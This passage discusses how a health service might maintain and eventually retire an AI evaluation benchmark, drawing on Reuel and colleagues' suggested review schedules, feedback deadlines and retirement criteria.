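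The service also needs a schedule for checking the whole test, perhaps once a year, and triggers for checking it sooner, such as new medical guidance, a new model or a clear change in what users ask about. Reuel and colleagues expect benchmark makers to check at least once a year that their code still works, and to answer users' reports within three months. They admit that both limits are somewhat arbitrary. They also give a benchmark full marks for feedback if it has no open reports, although it may have none because nobody uses it.

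They suggest retiring a benchmark when models reach its ceiling, when the task no longer matters or when a better test exists. The health service might also retire its test when most of the remaining failures turn out to be faults in the test. It should then tell the people who rely on the test, direct them to a replacement and archive the questions, rubric and scores. It should also mark the test as retired wherever its results appear, because people may otherwise keep quoting them.
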